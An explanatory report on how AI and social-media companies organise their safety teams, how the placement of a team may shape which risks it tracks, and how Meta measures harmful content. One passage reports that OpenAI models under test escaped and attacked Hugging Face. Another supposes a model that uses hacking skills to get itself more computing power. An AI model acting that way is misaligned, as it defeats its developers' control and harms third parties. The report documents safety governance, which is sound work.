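# Where AI safety teams sit in a company and which risks they track

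## What is an AI safety team, and what does its place in a company decide?

An AI safety team is a group of employees who find, measure and reduce the harm that their company's AI models and products may cause. One team may try to keep a chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon, while another looks for fraudsters who use it to write scam messages. The work goes by several names. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies and found it called responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety. They took this variety as a sign that the field had not yet settled on one way of working.

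Companies place safety work in five kinds of department: trust and safety, research, product, policy and legal. Whether this choice affects which risks they track is an open question. Safety staff who report to a company's lawyers might track different risks from those who report to its head of research, or pressure from the law and the press might lead both to track the same ones.

### The five departments on an ordinary day

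Trust and safety is the department that writes rules for users, detects abuse of a product and enforces the rules. *Key Functions and Roles*, from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes the department's jobs. For example, a policy manager may redraft the rule on hate speech while moderators check posts against the existing one. Data scientists estimate how much rule-breaking content is on the platform, and investigators trace networks of accounts that work together. In a small company one person may do all of this, and decisions on rules and enforcement then often "may go untracked", according to TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*.

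The research department trains and studies models. Its safety staff build and run tests, often before anyone outside the company has used the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks, describes one such test. Testers judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon by examining what it can contribute at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out the most help an attacker could get from it.

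Product teams build the features that customers use. They write requirements, set launch dates and run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature by giving each to a different group of users. Safety staff inside a product team can add their own measures to these tests. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had added measures of fairness and toxic language, so that engineers saw them beside the business figures.

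"Policy" has two meanings in these companies. Content policy staff write rules for users, which TSPA counts as a trust and safety job. Public policy staff deal with governments, regulators and charities, advise colleagues on political developments in each region, and run campaigns to shape opinion about the company. Here, "policy department" means the public policy staff.

Legal departments answer demands from police and regulators and advise product teams on the legal risks of current and planned products. Compliance staff, who check that the company follows the law, often work alongside the lawyers. New AI laws have added to this work. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company aims to use to meet Californian and European rules for the most capable models.

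### Reporting lines and tracked risks

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers above it, who decide its budget, goals and promotions. People may work day to day with a team outside their reporting line. For example, an engineer can work with a product team all week while the head of trust and safety decides whether they get promoted.

A tracked risk has a named owner, is measured repeatedly, and has a stated result that triggers action. A single study of a harm is not enough, nor is a dashboard if nobody has to act on any of its results. Even a small harm can be a tracked risk. For example, a weekly spam rate qualifies if somebody owns it and must act when it passes a set level.

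OpenAI uses the word more narrowly. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is an identifiable causal path to severe harm (plausible).
- Tests exist, or staff can construct them, that closely follow the potential for that harm (measurable).
- The harm could kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars (severe).
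- Nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools available in 2021 (net new).
- People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it (instantaneous or irremediable).

Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, at which the company must have safeguards before it deploys a model, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it needs them even during development. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to that threshold, so the criteria may change.

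Because a risk must be measurable to be tracked, tracking depends on what someone has already learned to measure. The severity requirement also excludes some risks. OpenAI left persuasion out of version 2, saying it did not fit the criteria, and handled it through usage rules and misuse investigations. The company also wrote that it was still studying how its models affect emotional well-being. That research may be careful and useful, but the framework attaches no threshold to it.

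### Advising on a release and stopping one

A team may be responsible for a measurement but have no power over what the company does with the result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results for a new model and recommends what to do. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's policy gives one person more power on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published commitments, quotes a passage that lists "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" among the duties of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The assessors could not tell whether the officer is part of the management that makes these decisions or an outside check on it.

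A safety team can also have very little influence in a company with formal procedures. An applied scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues described joining a major launch three months before the ship date and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Across the interviews, staff had far more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them because a fix, unlike a measurement, may delay a launch. Several thought this was appropriate and saw their job as giving information to product managers, who had to weigh it against cost and usefulness.

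OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The decision shows that safety findings can lead a company to stop a release, but it doesn't show whether any safety team had the power to stop it against the chief executive's wishes.

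### One team or many

TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, the fullest account by practitioners of where safety teams sit in a company, begins with two models. In the centralised model, one team under one head is responsible for the rules and their enforcement, and advises product teams from the first idea onwards. In the dispersed model, safety staff work throughout the company, and each reports to the head of a business unit.

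A centralised team can apply the same rules to every product, and everyone knows who is accountable. Its head may have a seat in high-level meetings. But colleagues may come to see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to conversations about new services. Dispersed staff hear about those services early because they work beside the people designing them. But the manager who sets their goals also wants growth, which gives staff a reason to play down concerns. Dispersal also makes safety work less consistent. TSPA imagines a company in which every service has built its own tool for reporting abuse, with separate reviewers who never talk to one another and may reach contradictory decisions.

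According to TSPA, most large technology companies have chosen the centralised model, though hybrids exist, especially where a company runs several services with hundreds of millions of users each. A central team must then divide its work by job (engineering, operations, policy), by service, or by type of abuse, with one group for spam and another for child safety, for example. Dividing it by type of abuse directly affects tracking, because only harms that the team has listed have an owner.

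TSPA also sets out what may follow from the head's own reporting line:

- **Chief executive:** the arrangement conventionally signals that safety is a major priority.
- **Chief operating officer:** safety work aligns closely with business needs, and may lose when it conflicts with revenue.
- **General counsel (the chief lawyer):** the team may concentrate on compliance and have little direct influence on new products.

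These are the judgements of experienced people, hedged with "can" and "may", and TSPA offers no data for them. They also come from companies that host users' posts. At a company that trains models, the model's own behaviour can also cause harm, and a department built to police users may be badly equipped to catch it. Judging whether a separate reporting line to the top changes outcomes requires evidence from industries that have tried it.

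### Three ways placement could matter

Where a safety team sits in a company could affect which risks the company tracks in at least three ways. Each is a hypothesis that evidence could count against.

**The data a team sees.** Staff can count only the problems they receive data about. Moderators receive user reports, researchers receive test results and lawyers receive complaints. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues described product teams that gave ethics staff no access to an interface matching what customers used, so the staff could audit the product only by writing scripts to scrape its data. Teams that knew more about product plans could base their quarterly goals on upcoming risks. If access to data matters, giving a team new data should change what it tracks even when its managers stay the same. Access should matter least in a company whose executives make every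 department share its records.

A team's place in the company may decide **the results by which managers judge it**, and those results may shape what it measures. An engineer in the same study wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team resisted because that "little sliver of content" would not "move their top line goals". Goals can also favour safety. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found recent cases in which people's performance targets had come to include good documentation of model evaluations, which kept them doing this laborious work. On this hypothesis, new targets should change what a team measures even if the team stays in the same part of the company.

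A safety team's place in a company decides whom it must persuade. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of ethics workers, describes people who depend on personal influence because formal structures give them little support. People in that position learn which arguments succeed. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed advised others to "use legal as the arbitrator", since a lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement can override an executive. This tactic has a drawback. Some participants saw their teams' goals shift towards compliance, which left too few resources for explaining how systems reach decisions and giving users control over them. A product manager said of fairness work that carried no legal risk and hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Most of this evidence concerns fixes that never happened,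 but the hypothesis also requires that staff stop measuring a harm once they expect nobody to listen. Some interviewees did narrow their requests and projects in advance, which suggests that this could happen.

Other explanations compete with all three. A company may create the department in response to a particular harm. Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, an account by staff of the video-call company Zoom, write that such teams are "most often born in a crisis". A department set up after a wave of abuse will naturally track abuse. Law may matter more than either the original harm or the department. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy ranked first in all of them, which they connect with existing privacy regulation. More than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed also mention that companies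 often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, which a new reporting line would not necessarily fix.

The available studies cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only two of the 161 used controlled experiments, and Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal or policy teams, so their interviews cannot be used to compare the five departments.

### An invented case: a user who depends on a chatbot

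The following case is invented, and the entries in the table are guesses about typical departments. A man moves to a new city and begins talking to a chatbot in the evenings. After three months he talks to it for four hours a night and has stopped answering his friends' messages. He breaks no rule, asks for nothing dangerous and gives the conversations high ratings.

| Department | What it would probably count | What his case adds to the count |
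|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Broken rules, user reports, conversations that mention self-harm | Nothing, unless he mentions self-harm |
| Research | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, perhaps a study of emotional reliance | Nothing in the tests, one participant if he happens to be in the study |
| Product | Time spent, return visits, ratings | A very satisfied customer |
| Policy | Questions from legislators, charities and journalists | Nothing until similar cases become public |
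| Legal | Complaints, lawsuits, duties that a statute names | Nothing until he or his family complains |

The product team has the best data on him and the strongest reason to see it as good news. Trust and safety staff would probably worry if they saw the logs, but he has done nothing to make them look.

Even a well-placed team might have no good way to measure emotional manipulation. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners who work on conversational systems struggle to assess it with existing toolkits, and that standard fairness software, designed for classifiers, largely lacks the means to evaluate a whole dialogue. The legal vocabulary also doesn't easily fit the manipulation of one person. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework illustrates "harmful manipulation" with influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, and the systemic risks it covers include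 single incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

To track his situation as a risk, a company would have to decide who is responsible for it, choose a measure (such as the monthly share of heavy users who report seeing less of other people), and set the level at which it would change the model. Any of the five departments could do this. Product could do it soonest because it already holds the usage logs, but the company judges product managers by hours of use, and they would have to accept a drop in those hours.

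## Where do safety teams sit at the leading AI companies?

The leading AI companies do not publish full charts of who reports to whom. Outsiders work out the structure from job listings, stock-market filings, company announcements and internal memos that reporters have seen. A job listing shows only where one role sat when the company posted it, and a memo usually covers a single change. OpenAI's safety teams have the fullest public record, partly because the company has rearranged them so often that several news outlets now keep a running list.

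### OpenAI replaces its trust and safety division

Until 2023 OpenAI had a trust and safety division like those at social media companies. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July of that year. The Information then reported that the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three groups, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*. Safety Systems took on the safe deployment of advanced models. Superalignment would look for ways to align AI smarter than humans, that is, to make it do what people intend. Preparedness would assess the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products are built on.

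All three remits concern models. None mentions the daily work of a trust and safety department, such as handling user reports and banning accounts, but that work continued. OpenAI's *Research and releases*, a web page with 56 entries on safety, includes investigations of influence operations and new protections for teenagers, alongside studies of how to monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI lists this work by subject, without reporting lines, so an outsider cannot tell who manages the investigators.

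### Superalignment and AGI Readiness end in 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team. The team received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Leike also complained that the team had struggled for compute, according to Lawfare.

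Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). If the New Yorker's figures are right, the team did not get the resources it was promised, even though a co-founder helped lead it and OpenAI had made the promise publicly.

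People also left without any announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. He described staff "individually giving up". These numbers are one former employee's estimate, and we can't tell from them whether the company stopped measuring anything as a result.

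The same summer, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team in 2023, to a different role in its research organisation, according to Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over the team.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and the team ended with his departure. It had advised on how well OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for AGI. Its research on economic effects continued under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, so counting only team closures would miss that work. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage did not specify where the rest of the staff would go.

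### Preparedness and its changing heads

Candela did not stay long either. In 2025 the AI newsletter Obsolete reported that he had left the post to become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team because he missed hands-on work after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", which advises on releases. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group.

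By December 2025 Candela was leading recruiting and Preparedness still had no permanent head. OpenAI advertised the job at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. The listing, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes, put the role inside Safety Systems, so one of the three groups of 2023 had by then become part of another. The new head would:

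- develop threat models, which describe how a harm could come about
- run tests of what models can do
- set the thresholds for each risk
- decide when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release.

These duties cover most of what tracking a risk involves. OpenAI still revised its list of risks while the post was vacant. It published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which Candela had helped to prepare, in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill the post.

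### The end of Mission Alignment

In the same month, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed another group and moved the group's seven employees to other teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the group. Achiam became "chief futurist" when it closed, and he resigned in July 2026.

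OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams, both now closed, had little in common. Superalignment did technical research on controlling AI that does not yet exist, while Platformer describes Mission Alignment as a small team that promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. The closure of Mission Alignment is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI stopped tracking any particular risk. Some lists of OpenAI's closed safety teams call Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, though Gizmodo writes only that it "seems to have been".

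### Safety and research merge in July 2026

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected many more people. WIRED reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

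Who Glaese reports to is less certain. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* places her under Chen, which is plausible because Chen runs research and announced the change. But the news reports on the memo describe the reporting line only up to Glaese.

Chen's first reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". His second was that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

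Chen and the critics could both be right. In TSPA's account, staff on dispersed teams hear about plans early but answer to a manager with competing goals. Testing either claim would require comparing what the teams measured before and after the merger, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Heidecke was already responsible for model alignment as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, so much of the work that moved was already research.

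The merger also came while other safety leaders were leaving, so its effects are hard to isolate. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left in late 2025. Agarwal left in July 2026, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. If OpenAI measures emotional reliance less often in 2027, the cause could be the new reporting line or the loss of the people who knew how to measure it.

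### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff within existing teams. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its planned stock-market listing. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* and other outlets repeated the account. The change drew particular attention because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

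An OpenAI spokesperson told journalists, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

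The news site TNW left its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), as first published and put the denial above it. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publication, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, OpenAI still assesses these risks, and different senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risk. No one disputes that Scandinaro gave up the post after about five months. He remains at the company and works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

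TNW and OpenAI disagree on whether the people who do safety work still form one team. TNW's original article put the responsible staff "inside the teams shipping the product", while OpenAI's statement puts all the leaders under the head of safety. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI did not name the leaders.

The difference matters more for who compares the tracked risks than for which risks are tracked. OpenAI's statement lists the same three areas that the Preparedness Framework already tracked, each with its own leader. The 2025 job listing, however, described one person who would set thresholds across all of them. According to OpenAI, Jain is now the lowest-ranking manager responsible for all three areas, and she also runs the company's other safety work. Unless she assigns it to someone, neither leader might handle a danger that crosses two areas, such as a model that uses its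 hacking skills to get itself more computing power.

TNW also gave a reason for splitting up such a team, which is that a central group can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". After the reported break-up, OpenAI did slow down its next model in August because of its cyber capabilities, though it has not said who made that decision.

### Anthropic: research, safeguards and an institute

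Anthropic has divided its safety work among several groups. Anthropic describes three in an account of its safety commitments:

- **Alignment Science** researches how to steer and control powerful AI systems and how to find out whether they are pursuing aims that their developers did not intend.
- **Safeguards** deals with people who misuse Claude, the company's model. Its work resembles that of a trust and safety department: it writes usage rules, builds automatic filters and investigates abuse.
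- **The Frontier Red Team** probes what new models are able to do. A red team is a group that attacks its own side's system in order to find weaknesses.

Little is public about who manages these teams. In 2024 Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic to lead alignment research, and TechCrunch reported that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Later that year Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer, so a leading alignment researcher's manager was also the person who had to approve releases. Anthropic has not said publicly who Safeguards reports to.

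Anthropic's planning documents divide safety work by subject rather than by team, and one subject may involve several teams. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its approach to severe risks, now requires the company to publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" with concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit, a new title. The institute also absorbed Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic said the institute's goal was to tell the world what the company learns, while building frontier systems, about the challenges AI poses. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

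Its first hires work on a range of subjects. Matt Botvinick, previously a research director at Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, is studying how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig worked on AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Her job is to connect the economics research to model training.

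A separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck handles Anthropic's lobbying. It covers the subjects on which the company has taken positions, including export controls, energy costs and rules on model safety.

This arrangement puts some of the people who look for dangerous abilities beside economists and social scientists, under a senior figure whose job is to inform the public. That could help findings reach governments and the press quickly. Its effect on decisions inside the company is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that the institute's findings will inform "how our company as a whole chooses to act", without saying which findings would require action.

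Sources describe the Frontier Red Team's remit differently. In its announcement, Anthropic says the team tests the outer limits of models' abilities in general. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes the team as responsible for cybersecurity risks. It gives the example of a project in which the team used Claude to find vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's code, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them on its own.

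Staff can also raise safety concerns without going through their managers. Anthropic lists an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The founders will largely run the company through a special share, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing.

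### xAI: safety in operations and product

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has changed owner and name so quickly that its structure is hard to follow. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By August 2026 the company's job listings called the unit SpaceXSI. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and will control the election of its board, so every reporting line at xAI ends with him.

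Those listings are the best public evidence of where safety staff work, and they point to three places. One is the Operations department, which was recruiting for the role in SpaceXSI's *Program Manager, Prohibited & Regulated Content* (2026). A group called Safety Operations enforces the company's rules. SpaceXSI's *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)* lists duties that include processing appeals, auditing automated decisions and labelling training data that helps bring Grok into line with the rules. *Manager, Safety Operations* describes a job in the same group that includes using data to spot new kinds of abuse.

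A second group, X Safety, looks after the social network. The job of *Quality Program Lead, X Safety* is to check the quality of content moderation across the company's global operations.

The third place is a product team. The Imagine team, which builds Grok's tools for generating pictures, video and audio, was hiring its own safety engineer to build safeguards, detection systems and tests. According to the advertisement, SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff*, the engineer should be able to protect users "without stifling innovation".

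None of these jobs involves research on whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developers' control. People at xAI may still do such research, since a team with no vacancies would not appear in the listings. There is no public information on who manages the safety groups between their own heads and Musk.

Investors who questioned SpaceX's filing pointed to staff departures at xAI and to a March post in which Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. In June a former engineer, who now heads a think tank on AI safety, sued, alleging that xAI fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His allegations are one side's account and don't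 establish how xAI treats safety staff in general.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The three older technology companies had large departments for user safety and legal compliance long before they released chatbots, and they have fitted AI work around those departments. The best descriptions of their structure date from 2023 to early 2026 and may be partly out of date.

Google splits the work between its AI laboratory and the rest of the company. In an April 2024 memo, chief executive Sundar Pichai moved the responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind to put them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams went to the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was expanding its AI testing. That same year, researchers at Google DeepMind described an AI safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. One part worked on severe risks from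 future systems, which included testing for dangerous capabilities, and another worked on the behaviour of the current Gemini models.

Google DeepMind also has review councils, which advise on projects but are not part of the reporting line. In 2025 its chief operating officer co-chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects, and co-founder Shane Legg led a council on AGI safety. The full reporting line above Dragan's organisation is not public.

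Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. Natasha Crampton led it in 2024 as chief responsible AI officer. Specialists elsewhere in the company do the hands-on work, including an AI red team that attacks products before release. In 2024, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott led a Responsible AI Council above these groups, so both the legal and engineering sides of the company were represented. In TSPA's terms this is a hybrid, because one office sets the rules and staff in many business units apply them.

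Meta's structure is less clear. It broke up a central responsible AI team in 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. In 2025 it gathered its AI development into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer. Business Insider identified Summer Yue as the director of alignment there in February 2026. Meta has not made public how many managers are between the alignment staff and Wang, or how the alignment staff divide work with the departments that moderate Facebook and Instagram.

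### The six companies compared

| Company | Main safety groups and their work | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems, with leaders for cyber risk, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement | Saachi Jain, who reported to Mia Glaese as of July 2026. Only a newsletter gives Glaese's manager |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science: research on controlling models | Jan Leike to Jared Kaplan in 2024 |
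| Anthropic | Safeguards: misuse of Claude | Not public |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute: limits of models' abilities, social effects, jobs | Jack Clark. The line above him is not public |
| Google | Google DeepMind: alignment, dangerous capabilities, Gemini's behaviour. Trust and Safety: testing of products | Anca Dragan led the DeepMind group in 2024. The full line is not public |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI: rules and reviews. AI red team: attacks on products | Natasha Crampton led the office in 2024, with a council under the president and the technology chief |
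| Meta | Alignment staff in Meta Superintelligence Labs | Under Alexandr Wang. The steps between are not public |
| xAI | Safety Operations and X Safety: enforcement and moderation. Imagine: safeguards for generated media | Ends with Elon Musk. The steps between are not public |

Team names are a poor guide to the work. Some staff in OpenAI's Safety Systems test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, while some in xAI's Safety Operations decide appeals from users. OpenAI's Preparedness and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team both look for dangerous abilities, but OpenAI wrote release restrictions into the job of its head of preparedness, and Anthropic has put its team in a unit that exists to inform the public. "Alignment" has referred to technical research at four of these companies and, for 16 months at OpenAI, to promoting a mission statement.

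An entry in the table can also go out of date within months. Superalignment lasted less than a year, and Scandinaro's time as head of preparedness was even shorter. This makes it harder to connect a company's structure with the risks it tests for, because work on one model can outlast the reporting line under which it began. If OpenAI's staff planned tests in June 2026 and published the results in September, they would have chosen what to measure under Heidecke and reported it under Jain. A fair comparison has to match each test with the reporting line in place when staff decided to run it.

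## What does a trust and safety department track, and what does it miss?

Lawsuits and former employees have revealed much more about trust and safety work at social media companies than at AI companies. Most of the material concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its staff measured harm by estimating how often people saw posts that broke the rules and by asking users what had happened to them. The two methods produced very different results for the same app. AI companies now police their users with much the same procedure, so they face the same measurement problem.

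### From a written rule to a published number

Trust and safety work runs in a cycle. Policy staff first decide what the company forbids and write a rule clear enough for many reviewers to apply consistently. Colleagues who deal with governments sometimes influence the wording.

Software then looks for breaches. The tools listed in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) include classifiers, which are models that score text or images for how likely they are to break a rule, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. On a social network, user complaints add to what the software finds.

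Trained staff review what the software flags. At OpenAI, they read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for closer investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up.

When reviewers find a breach of the rules, the company deletes the post, bans the user or, in a few cases, tells the police. Users can appeal. The department then counts its actions and publishes some of the totals.

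Images of child sexual abuse fit this cycle better than almost any other harm. They are illegal, the file itself is the evidence, software can recognise known copies, and US law requires companies to report them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports between January and June 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. Even this figure doesn't show the number of offenders, because it includes follow-up reports and OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image.

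Reviewers never see harms that break no rule, such as a lonely man's dependence on a chatbot. If a user moves a conversation to another app and breaks a rule there, the company has no record of it.

### Prevalence

A count of deleted posts mostly measures how hard a company looked. Meta therefore prefers prevalence, which is the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content:

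prevalence = views of rule-breaking content ÷ all content views

To estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, staff draw a random sample of views and judge whether the post in each one broke a rule. The sample can include posts that detection software missed. Because staff sample views rather than posts, a post with a million views counts far more than one that nobody saw. A department can track the figure each quarter and give managers a target for it.

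Prevalence is measured per view, but people view many posts. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break a rule, a prevalence of 0.05%, and a teenager views 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week. The chance that any one of those posts breaks no rule is 0.9995. If the views are independent, the chance that none of the 2,100 posts breaks a rule is 0.9995^2,100, or about 0.35. The teenager therefore has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one rule-breaking post that week.

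Recommendation systems show people more of what they have already looked at, so views are not independent. The teenagers in this example see an average of 1.05 such posts a week. If a tenth of them got all of those views, each of that tenth would see about ten a week, but the prevalence would still be 0.05%. A company that publishes only this figure doesn't show how the views are distributed among users.

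Exposure can also be frequent even when the percentage is low. *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Instagram's director of data science told a New Mexico jury in March 2026 that banned content makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on the platform. At that rate, teenagers who see 2,100 posts a week would each see about seven banned posts a week on average.

The same arithmetic weakens a well-known criticism of Meta by Arturo Béjar, who led safety engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. His *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* contrasts Meta's published prevalence for bullying and harassment in 2021, 0.08% of views, with the 28% of people who said in a survey that they had witnessed it in the past week. Both figures could be right even if Meta and the survey respondents defined bullying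 the same way. If views are independent, someone who sees only about 410 posts a week has a 28% chance of seeing at least one that breaks the rule. The stronger criticism concerns what Meta leaves out of its prevalence figure.

### Harms that never enter the numerator

In October 2021 Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about a comment his 16-year-old daughter had received on a video she made about cars: "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply but broke no rule. She could delete it or block the man who wrote it, but he could still write the same thing to somebody else. Because such comments break no rule, they don't raise prevalence, however many girls read them.

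Content that a platform's rules permit seems to cause much of the distress that users report. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, Béjar recalled that before 2015 well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook did not technically break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. According to Béjar's notes in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Facebook's own researchers found in data from 2018 that users rated content that came close to breaking the rules as harmful as content that broke them.

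Private messages are a second gap. A sexual message to a 14-year-old may have only one viewer, so even if a company counted it, it would barely affect a total that includes billions of views of posts and videos. Béjar says Meta published no figure for unwanted sexual advances.

Some harms also build up over many posts. A girl may feel worse about herself after an hour of looking at pictures of other people's bodies, even if a reviewer wouldn't remove any of them.

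Better reporting forms can reveal some of this. Béjar's team at Facebook gave 13- and 14-year-olds a form about bullying and harassment, and 11% of those who started it finished. The team rewrote the form with teenagers, using the teenagers' own words and asking what had happened and how they felt. Eventually 82% finished, although the new form had more steps and covered more kinds of problem. When Béjar returned in 2019, the tools were gone and the staff working on safety knew nothing about them.

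### Instagram's 2021 survey

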